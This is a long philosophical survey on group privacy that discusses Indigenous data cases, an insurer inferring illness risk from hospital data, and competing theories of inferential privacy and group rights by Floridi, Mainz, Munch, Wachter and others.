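This case is consistent with that of the Havasupai. Schmit and colleagues want the data to go to tribal governments, which answer to the people described in them, and they acknowledge that outsiders may use such data in ways that stigmatise a tribe. Arizona State used Havasupai blood for studies the tribe hadn't approved, and South Dakota withheld health data from the tribes that needed them. In both cases, people outside the tribes made the decision, which the movement for Indigenous data governance wants to change.

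### Why there are so few cases

All the groups in these cases are organised to some degree. The tribes have governments, the soldiers have commanders, and even the San, whose leadership is disputed, had organisations that could write to a journal. None of the cases involves the unorganised groups that worry many writers on profiling, such as people who share a postcode or a pattern of clicks.

That could mean that such groups are seldom harmed, or that nobody notices when they are. The known cases suggest that noticing depends largely on chance. Tilousi happened to attend a presentation, the Nuu-chah-nulth heard about an article, and a student happened to look closely at a map. Each case also involved something public, but an insurer doesn't publish its pricing rules, so people in G have nothing similar to find.

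Even if a customer in G suspected the hospital, she would struggle to prove it. Suppose the insurer has the hospital's table, its own past claims and a purchased file on postcodes, and all three suggest that people in G are ill more often. Any two of these sources would have led to the same price without the third, so no single source made the difference, although together they did. A court or researcher looking for the dataset that caused the harm might conclude that none of the three was responsible.

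Stigma is even harder to trace. To show that the schizophrenia research damaged the Havasupai's reputation, someone would need to know what their neighbours and employers thought of them before and after the research, and how many of those people had heard of it.

The known cases also involve wrongs unrelated to group privacy. Someone who rejects the idea of group privacy can still say that the Arizona researchers should have asked permission again before reusing the blood, and that armies are entitled to keep their bases secret. The cases are better evidence that group-level findings can hurt people than that the harm is a loss of privacy.

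### Do people see group privacy as something separate?

Another kind of evidence concerns whether people feel any difference between a threat to their own privacy and one to their group's. If nobody did, group privacy might interest only philosophers and lawyers.

After the Strava affair, Metzger and colleagues ran an experiment with an invented fitness app called FitNow. They found that people distinguish concern for the group from concern for themselves. The two concerns had separate effects on how people judged the app, on their use of it and on how far they would tolerate it.

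Two earlier experiments that Suh, Metzger and others published in 2018 suggest that people find it hard to separate their own privacy from "their" privacy, the combined privacy of a group's members. People can more easily distinguish a threat to themselves from a threat to the group as a whole, such as outsiders discovering that it exists.

Metzger and colleagues also define two threats that grouping can pose to a person. Others may publicly and correctly place her in a group against her will, as might happen to a soldier at a secret base, or they may place her in a group she doesn't belong to. The insurer that used a postcode as a proxy for G misclassified the neighbours who weren't in G. Better data would reduce the second threat but might well increase the first.

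The app was imaginary, and people don't always act on the privacy concerns they express. It's also useful to know whether anyone raises group privacy unprompted. Adarmouch, Felaefel and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives regarding privacy in clinical research among research professionals*, held nine focus groups in Egypt and Morocco between 2016 and 2018. The 53 participants included medical faculty, junior investigators, clinical research associates and members of ethics committees. The questions covered privacy in daily life, health care and research, and didn't mention groups.

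The subject came up in only one of the nine. A participant said that publishing a finding about a disease in a certain group would affect that group socially and probably economically, and another added that it could stigmatise a tribe. Somebody then asked whether this violated any individual's privacy, and somebody else asked whether a village could have its own privacy concerns. One participant gave the example of publishing that an area has four times the national rate of HIV, and called the issue "group privacy".

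So people who work with research data can arrive at the idea unprompted, but most of these discussion groups didn't. Their silence is weak evidence, because the questions led them towards individual patients. The researchers also recruited through their own professional networks, and they asked professionals rather than patients or villagers, whom the HIV figure would affect. In another discussion, one participant thought that reusing de-identified data without permission might have no consequences for the person and raise "no privacy concern", yet still be a violation. People may object to a use of data without thinking that privacy is the reason.

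*Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) found that people value the privacy of a picture differently when it is part of a group picture. Some adjusted what they shared to suit the others, but they tended to push for their own preference when the content mattered to them. The study has more to do with shared confidence than with inference, because everyone in the picture has a stake in the same information. The other people in the picture were strangers, so the results may not apply to a family or a congregation.

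*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) examines inferences about one person at a time. Participants rated the accuracy of AI-generated inferences about themselves and how comfortable they were with each one. The sensitivity of an inference affected their discomfort more when the inference was accurate. False inferences could also be worrying. One participant, whose income the AI had overestimated, didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. A burglar could also overestimate the incomes of a whole street, but participants judged only inferences about themselves.

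## Is drawing an inference about a group a breach of privacy or a different wrong?

The insurer in the hospital example counted anonymous patient records, asked its customers whether they belonged to group G, and drew a conclusion. If this invades anyone's privacy, then people can invade privacy just by reasoning from facts they obtained honestly. Some philosophers accept that, while others think there is nothing wrong with the reasoning and that only the higher price could be wrong.

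### Facts people never meant to reveal

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) start from a view they attribute to the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In 1975 Thomson argued that people who let something become public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. If someone leaves a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it, the visitor violates no right by looking. The same would seem to apply to anything the visitor can infer from the picture.

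The Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, reasoned in much the same way in 2014. Its app Radar scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted any of the writer's followers who had signed up. The charity did not ask the writers for permission, and said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. So many people objected that it withdrew the app for good nine days after the launch.

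Rumbold and Wilson think the charity wrongly assumed that people can waive a right without meaning to. A driver who leaves the keys in the car hasn't given the car away. Likewise, they argue, if people disclose information without realising that others could infer a further fact from it, and wouldn't have wanted to reveal that fact, they keep their right to privacy over it. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research. She doesn't know that a specialist could use it to detect a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her privacy, even though she published the DNA herself.

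Similarly, they argue that if Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and sets out to deduce the disorder from her stories, he infringes her right even if he tells nobody. They add some limits. Nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing, for instance that a friend who cooks badly did not spend the summer training as a chef. The duty covers only what one has reason to think a person wants to keep private, so researchers may look for flu in public tweets but not for suicidal thoughts. Other considerations can also outweigh the right. For example, it may be fine to tell your family that your sister has lost her job if they would help her.

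In the hospital example, a customer who ticks the box for G means to reveal that she belongs to G but not anything about her health, and the insurer has good reason to think she would rather keep that private. By Rumbold and Wilson's test, the insurer may infringe her right to privacy when it uses her answer to estimate her chance of being ill. Still, insurance applicants know that the company asks questions to estimate risk. A customer whose postcode raises her price has a stronger complaint, because she probably thought the company wanted her address so it could write to her.

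The insurer's earlier step, working out the 30% from anonymous records, is harder to judge. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether anyone's right is at stake when analysts work with aggregated data and don't try to identify individuals.

### If every step was innocent

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, that people who obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing. In another, Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that people with that truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones would have preferred to keep his politics to himself,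 but Mainz thinks Tim has done him no wrong. The argument borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point.

Mainz also imagines that Tim already knows about the correlation and knows he won't be able to stop himself from applying it. Rumbold and Wilson's view would then require Tim to look away when Jones drives up and to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, even though Jones would love him to listen. If Holmes can infringe a right by deducing something in his head, then a thought can infringe a right, which many philosophers refuse to accept.

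These are real difficulties, but the argument from innocent steps has a gap, because inferring is one of the steps and whether it is innocent is the point in dispute. Mainz's principle also excuses less than it seems to. Mainz accepts that Tom might have obtained the facts by deception if he had asked Smith for them because he knew what they would reveal, and knew that Smith neither realised this nor wanted it. The principle would then not apply. An insurer does nearly the same when it asks about a harmless-looking trait because it predicts illness, without saying why it is asking. Mainz is also willing to concede that companies obtained much of their data illegitimately.

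### Seeing a fact and betting on it

Holmes ends up knowing that Annabel has the disorder, whereas the insurer knows only that 30% of the patients who share a feature with its customer had the condition. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues that earlier defenders of privacy against inference overlooked this difference. Someone who X-rays a safe sees what is inside and can simply believe it, but someone who reasons that Alice has a certain feature, and that most people with that feature have a certain secret, can have only some degree of confidence that she has the secret. That may not be enough to violate her privacy.

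Munch argues that some statistical inferences violate privacy just as objectionably as looking does, because the reasons it is wrong to X-ray the safe can also apply to a guess. One possible reason is that people should have some control over how they appear to others, and a confident guess can take that control away too. Another is that the snooper might use the secret to do harm, and a bigot who is 95% sure that a man is gay can harass him as easily as one who is certain.

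The argument is strongest when an inference is nearly as reliable as direct observation. The insurer's inference about G is much less reliable, because any given customer in G probably doesn't have the condition. The customers in the earlier example who declined to provide a clean test result have a stronger case, because the insurer could infer a 75% chance that each of them had the condition.

People normally complain about their privacy because somebody found out the truth. If 35,000 of G's 50,000 members don't have the condition, it would be odd for them to say that the insurer had discovered something private about their health. Their complaint is that it charged them for an illness they don't have. Munch, however, sees arguments on both sides of whether a gay man loses privacy when misleading evidence makes others almost certain that he is straight.

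Other philosophers explain this complaint without mentioning privacy. Jorgensen, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that relying on statistics exposes everyone in the group to new risks, which raises the stakes of a mistake and therefore the amount of evidence needed. Evidence that traces back to a person's own voluntary behaviour can lower the stakes. A driver who pays more after three speeding fines could have slowed down, but there may be nothing a healthy member of G could have done. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, defend the idea that judging people purely by statistics about their group fails to respect them as individuals. Both explanations would still apply if everyone had long known the 30% figure, which is a good sign that they are not about privacy.

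### Do people who share their data wrong the others?

In an earlier example, 200 volunteers from G gave the insurer enough data to raise the price for the other 49,800 members. Munch and Mainz argue in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that such volunteers mostly don't share the blame, even if the insurer's inference breaches the other members' privacy. The two philosophers disagree about whether inference itself can violate privacy.

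Their paper opens with identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and posts the news online. His brother Carl, who took a similar test years ago and told nobody, is furious. Peter claims the right to share facts about himself, and Carl claims the right to stop others from learning facts about him.

Munch and Mainz grant that Carl may have a point, but they don't think it extends to many other cases because, they argue, people can only fairly have duties that depend on facts they are able to find out. They imagine Miles, who is worried about his brother and describes the brother's odd behaviour to a friend, taking care not to mention his health. The friend happens to have read many medical journals and works out what is wrong. Miles had no way of knowing this would happen. If he had a duty to prevent it, he could never be sure of meeting it,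 and he might keep quiet about many things that were safe to discuss.

Munch and Mainz also argue from fairness. Suppose Carl's right covers what others can infer from Peter's disclosures. When Carl discloses something about himself, he either permits others to infer whatever they can from it or he doesn't. If he does, he will give away secrets without realising it. If he doesn't, Peter has to answer for unpredictable inferences about Carl, while Carl never has to answer for the ones that follow from his own words. They find both results unfair and conclude that sharing a fact about yourself doesn't wrong the people it lets others draw conclusions about, and doesn't waive any right you may have against inferences about yourself.

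The twins are an exception because everybody knows that identical twins have the same DNA, so Peter could see what he was revealing about Carl. The volunteers in G are much more like Miles, and it seems right not to blame them.

The hospital is less like Miles. Munch and Mainz accept that people who release anonymous databases have a duty to guard against re-identification, because professionals know about that risk and can act on it. A hospital that publishes group membership next to a diagnosis can likewise foresee that somebody will compare the two, so it may owe the members of G some care, even if no patient does. Munch and Mainz leave open whether companies that exploit such connections have a duty to stop, and whether people owe one another stricter privacy laws.

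### The smokers' veto

The philosophers who separated shared confidence from inferential privacy in 2020 also asked whether anyone could have a right to inferential privacy. If the right were absolute, nobody could draw a valid conclusion about a person or group without permission. They gave two main reasons to reject an absolute right.

A right not to have inferences drawn about one's group can't be absolute, for two reasons. First, an absolute right would have let smokers forbid the discovery that smoking causes cancer. The discovery exposed every smoker to higher insurance prices, and a smoker who couldn't quit might well have cared more about the price than about the science. But it also mattered to people who had not started smoking, including people not yet born, and smokers were not entitled to decide for them. Researchers nearly always want conclusions that hold beyond the people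 they study, so an absolute right would end most social science and public health research. Second, people can't help drawing some inferences, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

They allow that people might still have a more limited right to as much inferential privacy as possible without unreasonably burdening others, but admit that the boundaries of this right would often be unclear.

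The point about involuntary inferences doesn't help the insurer. A doctor who treats many people from G may not be able to help noticing how many of them have the condition, but an insurer that counts 10,000 records does so deliberately. The smoking argument does justify the counting, but not every use of the result. If epidemiologists could publish the rate in G but insurers were forbidden to use it in setting prices, science would lose very little.

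Other customers would lose something. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers who resemble the hospital's patients, each customer with the condition costs it €1,000 a year, and it passes on exactly this cost:

| | Customers | Yearly charge if the insurer prices by group | Yearly charge if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group G | 2,000 | €300 | €140 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | €100 | €140 |

A right that stopped the insurer from using G would save each customer in G €160 and cost each of the others €40. Whether G has such a right depends on whether €40 is an unreasonable cost, which isn't a question about privacy. Many people would say that the others shouldn't have to pay if G were smokers, but should if G were people with an inherited trait. The insurer's knowledge is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the people in G could have avoided the risk and in how far strangers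 ought to share each other's bad luck. So the smoking argument leaves room for a limited right, but in a case like this the right's limits depend almost entirely on ideas of fairness.

### Discrimination, inequality or misuse

The insurer's wrong may instead be discrimination. If G is an ethnic group, members can object to the higher price on that ground without any theory of group privacy. This objection is harder to make for groups that anti-discrimination law doesn't recognise, which *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines. Some are familiar, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. Others consist of people whose mouse movements or web traffic share a pattern that no human could make sense of. Wachter finds that North American and European law protect these groups only when they correspond to a protected one, which they rarely do.

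The usual reasons for protecting a group don't fit dog owners well. They have no history of oppression. A company that charges them more probably doesn't think they are worth less than other people, and it may be impossible to show that any other group gets better treatment.

Wachter wants the law to protect these groups anyway, because its underlying purpose is to give people access to basic goods and control over their own lives. Students who know that a university wants good grades can work for them, but people can't do the same when their clicks have put them in a group they have never heard of, whose definition may change tomorrow. In practice, they are as unable to change the feature as if they had been born with it, which Wachter calls *artificial immutability*. Wachter's proposed reforms overlap with a "right to reasonable inferences".

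This helps explain why smokers seem to have less to complain about than the owners of a red Corsa and a Jack Russell. Smokers know why they pay more and can try to quit, while the Corsa owners would have to find out about the rule before they could avoid it by selling the car. Wachter's theory also explains why an accurate prediction can be unfair, but it is about decisions, such as who gets a loan and at what price. The Havasupai objected to published claims about their ancestry, and their objection doesn't depend on anyone having refused them a loan or a job.

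Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, thinks that privacy law is based on a misunderstanding of why companies collect data. They mainly want to learn how people resemble one another, so they can apply what they learn from one person to everyone with the same features. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* calls these connections "horizontal data relations" and treats them as central to the companies' business. In the hospital example, the records of 2,000 patients are valuable to the insurer because of what they suggest about the other 48,000 people in G. Viljoen accepts that such practices can erode individual autonomy, but thinks the main wrong is unjust social relations, in which the use of data creates or deepens inequality.

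Unlike a theory about individual control, this one gives the 48,000 a complaint of their own. It also fits the contrast between the insurer and a clinic that uses the same 30% to decide where to offer tests, and it can explain why it was wrong to withhold health data from tribes that needed them. But it makes the complaint depend on who is in G. If they are poor, the higher price worsens an existing inequality, but if they are yacht owners with bad backs, it doesn't, and they seem to have no complaint. That may well be the right answer about yacht owners, but it leaves the question of their privacy largely unanswered, because the insurer has learned just as much about them as it would about a poor group.

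A simpler diagnosis is that knowing something about people doesn't wrong them unless somebody misuses the knowledge. *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022) defends a particularly strong version. It argues that people can control how they get information and how they use it, because these are actions, but that acquiring information is only ending up in a certain state of mind. So people can have rights against burglary or blackmail, but no right that others not know something. Mainz argues similarly about Facebook, which inferred facts about people without accounts from what their friends had shared. Mainz thinks that if Facebook did wrong, it may be because it used its inferences to manipulate voters. The philosophers who proposed the smoking argument likewise suspect that the supposedly new threat to groups is the familiar problem of harmful uses of general knowledge.

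This fits the hospital example better than any of the other diagnoses, because most of the complaint would disappear without the higher price. But the insurer acts, rather than merely forming a belief, when it buys data and pays people to analyse them. Waiting for misuse also poses a practical problem, because customers may never see the pricing rule. Lawmakers might therefore have good reason to restrict the analysis itself, even if it wrongs nobody.

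### A figure that nobody uses

One way to isolate privacy is to imagine a case without the other possible wrongs. Suppose the insurer's analyst works out the 30% accurately and lawfully, then files it away and never uses it. Prices stay the same, and there is no discrimination, new inequality or misuse. If the insurer has still wronged G, privacy is the most likely explanation.

This kind of wrong is easy to identify when it concerns one person. Most people would feel wronged by a stranger who read their diary, even if the stranger never told anyone. Thomson would agree, but would say that the wrong was in looking, because nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". Munch doubts this claim and explores whether privacy rights might affect what people ought to believe.

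But the figure in the drawer differs a good deal from the diary. The stranger gets around the writer's attempt to keep something to herself and learns about her in particular. Holmes does both to Annabel. The analyst learns about no one in particular and doesn't get around any attempt at secrecy, since people in G haven't tried to hide the 30% and quite possibly don't know it. G has certainly lost some inferential privacy, but a loss needn't be a wrong. A man who falls off his bicycle in front of his neighbours loses a little privacy, but they have done nothing wrong by seeing it.

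The patients may have a complaint that the rest of G lacks. On the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which Munch and Mainz discuss, information should be shared only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Patients tell a hospital about their illnesses to get treatment. Some may feel that an insurer shouldn't have that information, even if the insurer never uses it and no names are attached. That would be a reason to limit who receives hospital data. It wouldn't give the 48,000 others a complaint, because none of their information has been passed on.

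Now suppose the analyst uses the company's data to list the customers who are probably gay, in a country where homosexuality is a crime, and puts the list in the drawer. This seems wrong even if nobody ever reads it. One reason is that a burglar or the police could find the list. But the analyst has also pried into something that particular people were trying to hide, which would be true even if the analyst had burned the list immediately. Each person on the list can make this complaint separately. If the analyst had only estimated that 4% of all customers were gay, without trying to identify them, it would be much harder to say whose privacy had suffered.

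A fact about a group can be more like the diary if the group is hiding it. Somebody who studied Strava's map, found a secret base and told no one would have got around the soldiers' efforts to hide it without learning any of their names. This looks like a breach of privacy because the soldiers shared a secret and the inference was a way of getting at it. People in G share no such secret, so their case against the insurer rests mostly on the price it charges.

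## Can a group hold a right to privacy that its members do not hold separately?

If the insurer in the hospital example breached a right to privacy, that right may have belonged to each of the 50,000 people in group G separately, or to G itself, which would make it a group right in the strong sense. The difference affects who can waive the right and how long it lasts. If each member holds her own right, she can waive only that one, and it ends with her. If G holds the right, no single member can waive it, and it would outlast everyone now in the group.

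### Floridi's argument

The best-known defence of a right that belongs to the group is Luciano Floridi's chapter in Taylor and colleagues' 2017 volume. Floridi doesn't try to prove from scratch that groups have a right to privacy. He assumes that the idea is plausible and sets out to answer people who think that groups aren't real, that they can't hold rights, or that any privacy they have is really their members'. The argument runs roughly as follows:

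1. People design groups. Someone has a purpose and chooses the features that matter for it, and this determines who is in the group. So profiling creates the very group whose privacy it may breach.
2. A group can have properties that none of its members has, and a right could be one of them.
3. Some privacy does belong to a group as a whole, such as the privacy of a private funeral.
4. Privacy protects the information that makes someone who they are. Groups have identities of this kind too, so they also have something for privacy to protect.
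5. A group can therefore hold a right to privacy that its members do not hold separately.

The claim about design answers the worry that there are too many possible groups to protect. Counting the empty group and groups of one, *n* people can form 2ⁿ groups, so 33 people can form about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. Nobody could check that all of these groups had their rights respected. Floridi replies that nobody needs to, because a group only matters once someone picks it out for a reason. He mentions an American lawsuit over Electrolux clothes dryers that allegedly could catch fire. The complaint came first, and it defined the group as people who had bought certain dryers between 2002 and 2011.

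This shows that a group can be real enough to matter even if its members have never met, but not that picking out a group gives it a right. When the insurer separated G from its other customers, it also created the group "everyone else" and learned that 10% of them have the condition. If being profiled were enough to give a group a right, this second group would have the same claim as G, even though its members pay less as a result of the profiling.

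Floridi explains the claim about properties with a pile of books that a department has to move to another building:

| Property | Does each book have it? | Does the pile have it? | Matching view of group rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having an author | Yes | No | Sceptical: only the members have rights |
| Catching fire easily | Yes | Yes | Moderate: the group has a right because each member has it |
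| Being too heavy for one person to move | No | Yes | Strong: the group has a right that no member has |
| Being able to fly | No | No | None |

Floridi's example of moderate group privacy is a Californian law that lets minors delete things they have posted online. Minors as a group have this right only because each minor has it. A nation's right to govern itself is a strong group right, since no citizen holds part of it. Floridi thinks a private funeral is also a strong case. The friends and relatives want to keep other people away, and he finds it very odd to say that each mourner separately has a right to a private funeral.

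The table shows that strong group rights are logically possible. But the pile weighs exactly what the books weigh together, so it isn't very independent of them. Some group rights might be similar. Perhaps no member has enough at stake to demand anything alone, but all of them together do. They would then have a right that none of them holds separately, even if the group is nothing more than its members.

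On Floridi's account, a person or group *is* its information, in the sense in which a family's memories and customs are part of the family. He compares a breach of privacy to kidnapping rather than trespass, and describes the right to privacy as protection against unknown, undesired or unintentional changes to one's identity. This account replaces two more familiar ones. The first is that privacy matters because breaches have bad consequences, which Floridi thinks supports moderate group privacy at most. The second is that people own the information about themselves, but copying information doesn't take it away from its owner, as theft would.

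That works quite well for a family or a congregation, but it is hard to combine with the claim that profiling creates groups. If a company's software creates a cluster by listing some features, the cluster's only identity is that list. The company can't have changed that identity without permission, because the identity didn't exist until the company made it up. Floridi partly answers this by saying that people often object to being grouped at all. He compares them to a slice that objects to having been cut from the cake. But the slice didn't exist before the cut, whereas the people existed before anyone grouped them, so the objection seems to be theirs rather than the group's.

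Floridi also argues that most people are sardines and very few are Moby-Dicks. The net is meant for the shoal, so saving a sardine requires protecting the shoal. This is a good reason to have rules about groups, but the argument is moderate, as he acknowledges, because the purpose of protecting the group is still to protect its members.

### What rights are for

Whether G could hold a right depends partly on what rights do for the people who have them. *Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information* (Asgarinia, 2024) outlines the two main theories.

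According to the *interest theory*, rights protect their holders' interests. In Joseph Raz's version, someone has a right if her well-being is a good enough reason to put others under a duty. Children have a right to education, even if they would rather stay at home, because it matters so much to their well-being that other people have to provide it.

According to the *will theory*, which Asgarinia associates with H. L. A. Hart, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. If Ben owes Carla €100, only Carla can demand the money or cancel the debt. Hart called the holder "a small scale sovereign". A well-known objection to the theory is that it implies babies have no rights, because they can't exercise this kind of control.

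To hold a right in the strong sense, a group needs an interest of its own according to the interest theory, and a way of making decisions according to the will theory. A football club has both. Suppose a Juventus player has a personal problem that stops him from training. The club wants to keep this from its next opponents, and would want to even if the player didn't mind who knew. It has officers who can decide whom to tell, and it would still be the same club if every player left.

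### The reply from 2020

The Juventus example comes from "Two Concepts of Group Privacy" (2020), which separates shared confidence from inferential privacy. The paper agrees with much of what Floridi says and accepts as plausible that a family or a team holds a right to privacy as a group. But the mourners at a private funeral are an organised group with a shared confidence, whereas large datasets mostly threaten the inferential privacy of unorganised groups. The funeral therefore doesn't show that G has a right against the insurer.

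On the interest theory, they argue, an unorganised group has no interests beyond those of its members. Each customer in G would like to pay less, and one can add these wishes together, but G has no further wish of its own. They imagine a model that makes accurate predictions about people who drive a red car, eat rice and have long hair, and say it would be strange to speak of these people's common good. On the will theory, G can't control anyone's duties because its members don't know that they are a group. If anyone has a right to inferential privacy, it is the individuals, and the right would have to be limited so that smokers couldn't veto cancer research.

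The philosophers leave open whether an organised group, such as a tribe, could hold a strong right to inferential privacy. Their conclusion covers only inferences about unorganised groups, the case that worries most writers on profiling.

The argument about the will theory is convincing, at least to anyone who accepts that theory. The argument about the interest theory relies too much on what the members know. If a town's water contains lead, the residents have an interest in clean water before anybody tests it. People in G can likewise have an interest in the insurer's rule without having heard of it. The remaining point is that their interests merely add up, but Raz thinks such interests can sometimes support a group right.

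### Rights that people hold jointly

Asgarinia distinguishes two sorts of group right. A *corporate* right belongs to the group as a separate entity. For example, a trade union may have a right to call a strike even if some of its members would do better by negotiating alone. A *collective* right belongs to the members jointly, although none of them has it alone. The residents of a town might have a collective right to live in a beautiful place. For Raz, such a right exists when people have an interest in some public good as members of a group, and their interests together justify a duty that no single member's interest would.

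In the earlier pricing example, adding up customers' interests supports a right of this sort for G only if there is some further reason, such as fairness, to give its members' money more weight. A ban on using group G would save each of the insurer's 2,000 customers in G €160 a year, which may be too little for any one of them to demand that the insurer ignore a useful statistic. Together they would save €320,000, but the other 8,000 customers would each pay €40 more, which also comes to €320,000.

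Asgarinia rejects the collective right for a different reason. Raz reserves such rights for goods from which it is logically impossible to exclude anyone in the society, such as the general benefits of living in a cultured society. He thinks the right to clean air is an individual one, because only the limits of technology stop someone from supplying it to some people and not others. Asgarinia argues that the privacy of a group found by an algorithm fails this test because some members could miss out on it. For instance, the insurer could stop using G to set prices for existing customers but keep using it for new ones.

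That seems right about prices, but less so about publications. The researchers who published findings about Havasupai ancestry couldn't have made an exception for one member of the tribe, and withholding the findings would have benefited every member. So whether a group's inferential privacy is a collective good in Raz's sense may depend on what outsiders do with the inference.

Asgarinia proposes a duty to protect vulnerable groups that doesn't depend on a group right. In the main example, researchers find that 88% of people with certain shopping habits are gay, and a government hostile to gay people uses the habits to deny them jobs or education. Anyone who might obtain such information has a duty not to if doing so is likely to lead to harm. This principle explains why a clinic may use a statistic that a hostile government may not. But Asgarinia says the duty is owed to the vulnerable,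 and many philosophers would say that if you owe someone a duty, that person has a right. The proposal may therefore be closer to an individual right than it looks.

### Can the right begin after the harm?

The philosophers who replied to Floridi in 2020 accept that an unorganised group can become organised and then hold rights as a group. If some people in G find out about the price and form an association, they may then hold a right as a group, but the insurer may already have been overcharging them for years.

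Suppose the insurer counted the hospital's records in 2020, raised its prices in 2021, and the association began in 2024. If only organised groups can hold the right, G had no right for the insurer to breach in 2020 or 2021. Requiring organisation also seems to reward secrecy, because an insurer that hides its rule well enough may never face a group with a right against it.

Someone who doesn't exist yet can be wronged. If a factory buries poison that injures a child born ten years later, the factory has wronged the child, who would have existed without the poison and been healthier. But the association exists only because of the higher price, so it can't complain that the price left it worse off than it would otherwise have been, though its members can.

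A right that begins in 2024 could still be useful. The insurer makes a new decision each time it renews a policy at the higher price, and the association could object to renewals from then on. For the earlier years, the members would have to rely on rights they already held individually. The 2020 reply allows for this, because it lets individuals, or others acting in their names, seek a remedy. But a group right would then add little for people who haven't organised, who are the least able to protect themselves.

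On Floridi's view, G has a right from the start, which avoids the odd gap between 2020 and 2024. Yet he grants that people may never discover that someone has profiled them, and that they can react as a group only if they do. In practice, G would have to wait just as long to react.

It also isn't clear how much of G has organised. If 300 people join the association, the other 49,700 remain unorganised. The insurer could offer the 300 a discount to drop their complaint. If they accepted, and G's right had passed to the association, everyone else would lose that right without being asked.

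### Other attempts to find a right-holder

A philosopher argued in 2017 that algorithmic groups, such as dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly, can have rights without being aware of themselves or able to act. On this view, they have an interest as a group in "inviolate personality", a phrase from Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on privacy. Here it means that nobody should add to or alter a group's identity without consent, whether or not doing so causes further harm.

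The argument starts from the fact that a profile doesn't belong to any one of the people in it. If one member defaults on a loan, a lender may start to see the others as riskier, so all of them have a stake in the features that define the group. The group can't speak for itself, but people can still wrong it, just as they can wrong a baby. A company could make an educated guess about what the group would want. The right might give somebody control over how companies use the data, or only oversight, or just encourage companies to explain what they do. The philosopher calls this conclusion tentative and adds that, if these groups can't hold rights, the same protections could rest on individual rights or on a duty that companies have.

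The argument about shared features gives a good reason not to let any one member control the profile, but it doesn't show that the group itself should have a claim. Two people who own a flat together both have a say in selling it, but the pair isn't a third owner. An insurer might offer the Welsh dog owners a discount because they exercise. If nobody asked for their consent, the profile still breaches their inviolate personality. The only way to guess what the group would say about it is to ask what its members would say, and most of them would presumably take the discount.

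The law professor Alessandro Mantelero looks for an interest that belongs to the group even if its members disagree. He uses the legal scholar Dwight Newman's distinction, in which an interest is *aggregative* if everyone in the group shares it without conflict and *non-aggregative* if their views conflict. A non-aggregative interest, such as protecting the environment, is collective because of a basic value of the society the members live in.

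Mantelero gives the example of a lender that judges people by the average credit record of their neighbourhood. Some residents may not mind how the lender uses their data, but he argues that people in the area still have a general interest in not being labelled as likely defaulters. He proposes a right to "collective privacy", which would limit the harm that discriminatory or invasive uses of data do to a group. This right has little to do with secrecy. The members of such groups don't know one another, and Mantelero thinks this makes it more important for somebody to represent them. The 2020 reply takes it as a sign that there is no collective interest to represent.

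Newman's definitions support them. Mantelero quotes one that requires people in a collectivity to identify with it in some non-trivial way, and people in G don't. His answer seems to be that a cluster is only a small part of a larger group, such as consumers, who all have an interest in fair treatment. This makes the right easier to understand, but the right would then belong to consumers in general and not to the cluster. That may be better, because equality matters to all of them.

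Puri (2022), in *The group right to privacy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, divides the right into four:

- a person's right to protect the social identity she gets from belonging to groups;
- a person's right not to have algorithms group her;
- a right that some organised groups hold themselves;
- a right to "mutual privacy", which protects an interest that people have in common.

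All four have an exception for contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A Theory of Group Privacy* sets out the same scheme without mutual privacy.

Despite the name, Puri's scheme is closer to the 2020 reply than to Floridi's view. It gives organised groups a strong right but leaves protection against algorithmic grouping with individuals. Its most original part is mutual privacy, which *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy* (Puri, 2023) bases on people's shared genetic, social and democratic interests and their common vulnerability to algorithms. Puri calls mutual privacy a participatory good because people have to act together to protect it.

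The legal philosopher Denise Réaume, whose work Asgarinia discusses, sets a stricter standard for such goods. People must need one another to enjoy them as well as to produce them. Clean air takes many people's efforts, but one person could enjoy it alone, so she treats the right to it as individual. Mutual privacy looks a lot like clean air. As few as 200 volunteers can reveal the rate of illness in G, so nearly everyone would have to cooperate to keep it hidden. But a member would benefit from the lower price even if nobody else did. Puri's democratic interest may meet the standard better, because people can't hold a free public debate alone.

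The dispute is still open. *The group right to privacy in the age of AI* defends the strong right in *Contemporary debates in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026), which pairs essays defending opposite views. Even if this right exists, a group would need legal personality to enforce it in court, as the research partnership Data-Pop Alliance points out. Groups that exist only in a dataset don't have legal personality.

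### A tribe, carriers of a gene variant and a nameless cluster

The views differ most about groups that nobody has organised. The table shows who would hold a right to privacy on each of them:

| View | A tribe | Carriers of a gene variant | A cluster found by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi's strong right | The tribe | The carriers as a group, once someone groups them | The cluster |
| The 2020 reply | The tribe, for shared confidences; left open for inferences | At most each carrier | At most each person in it |
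| Inviolate personality | The tribe | The carriers as a group | The cluster, tentatively |
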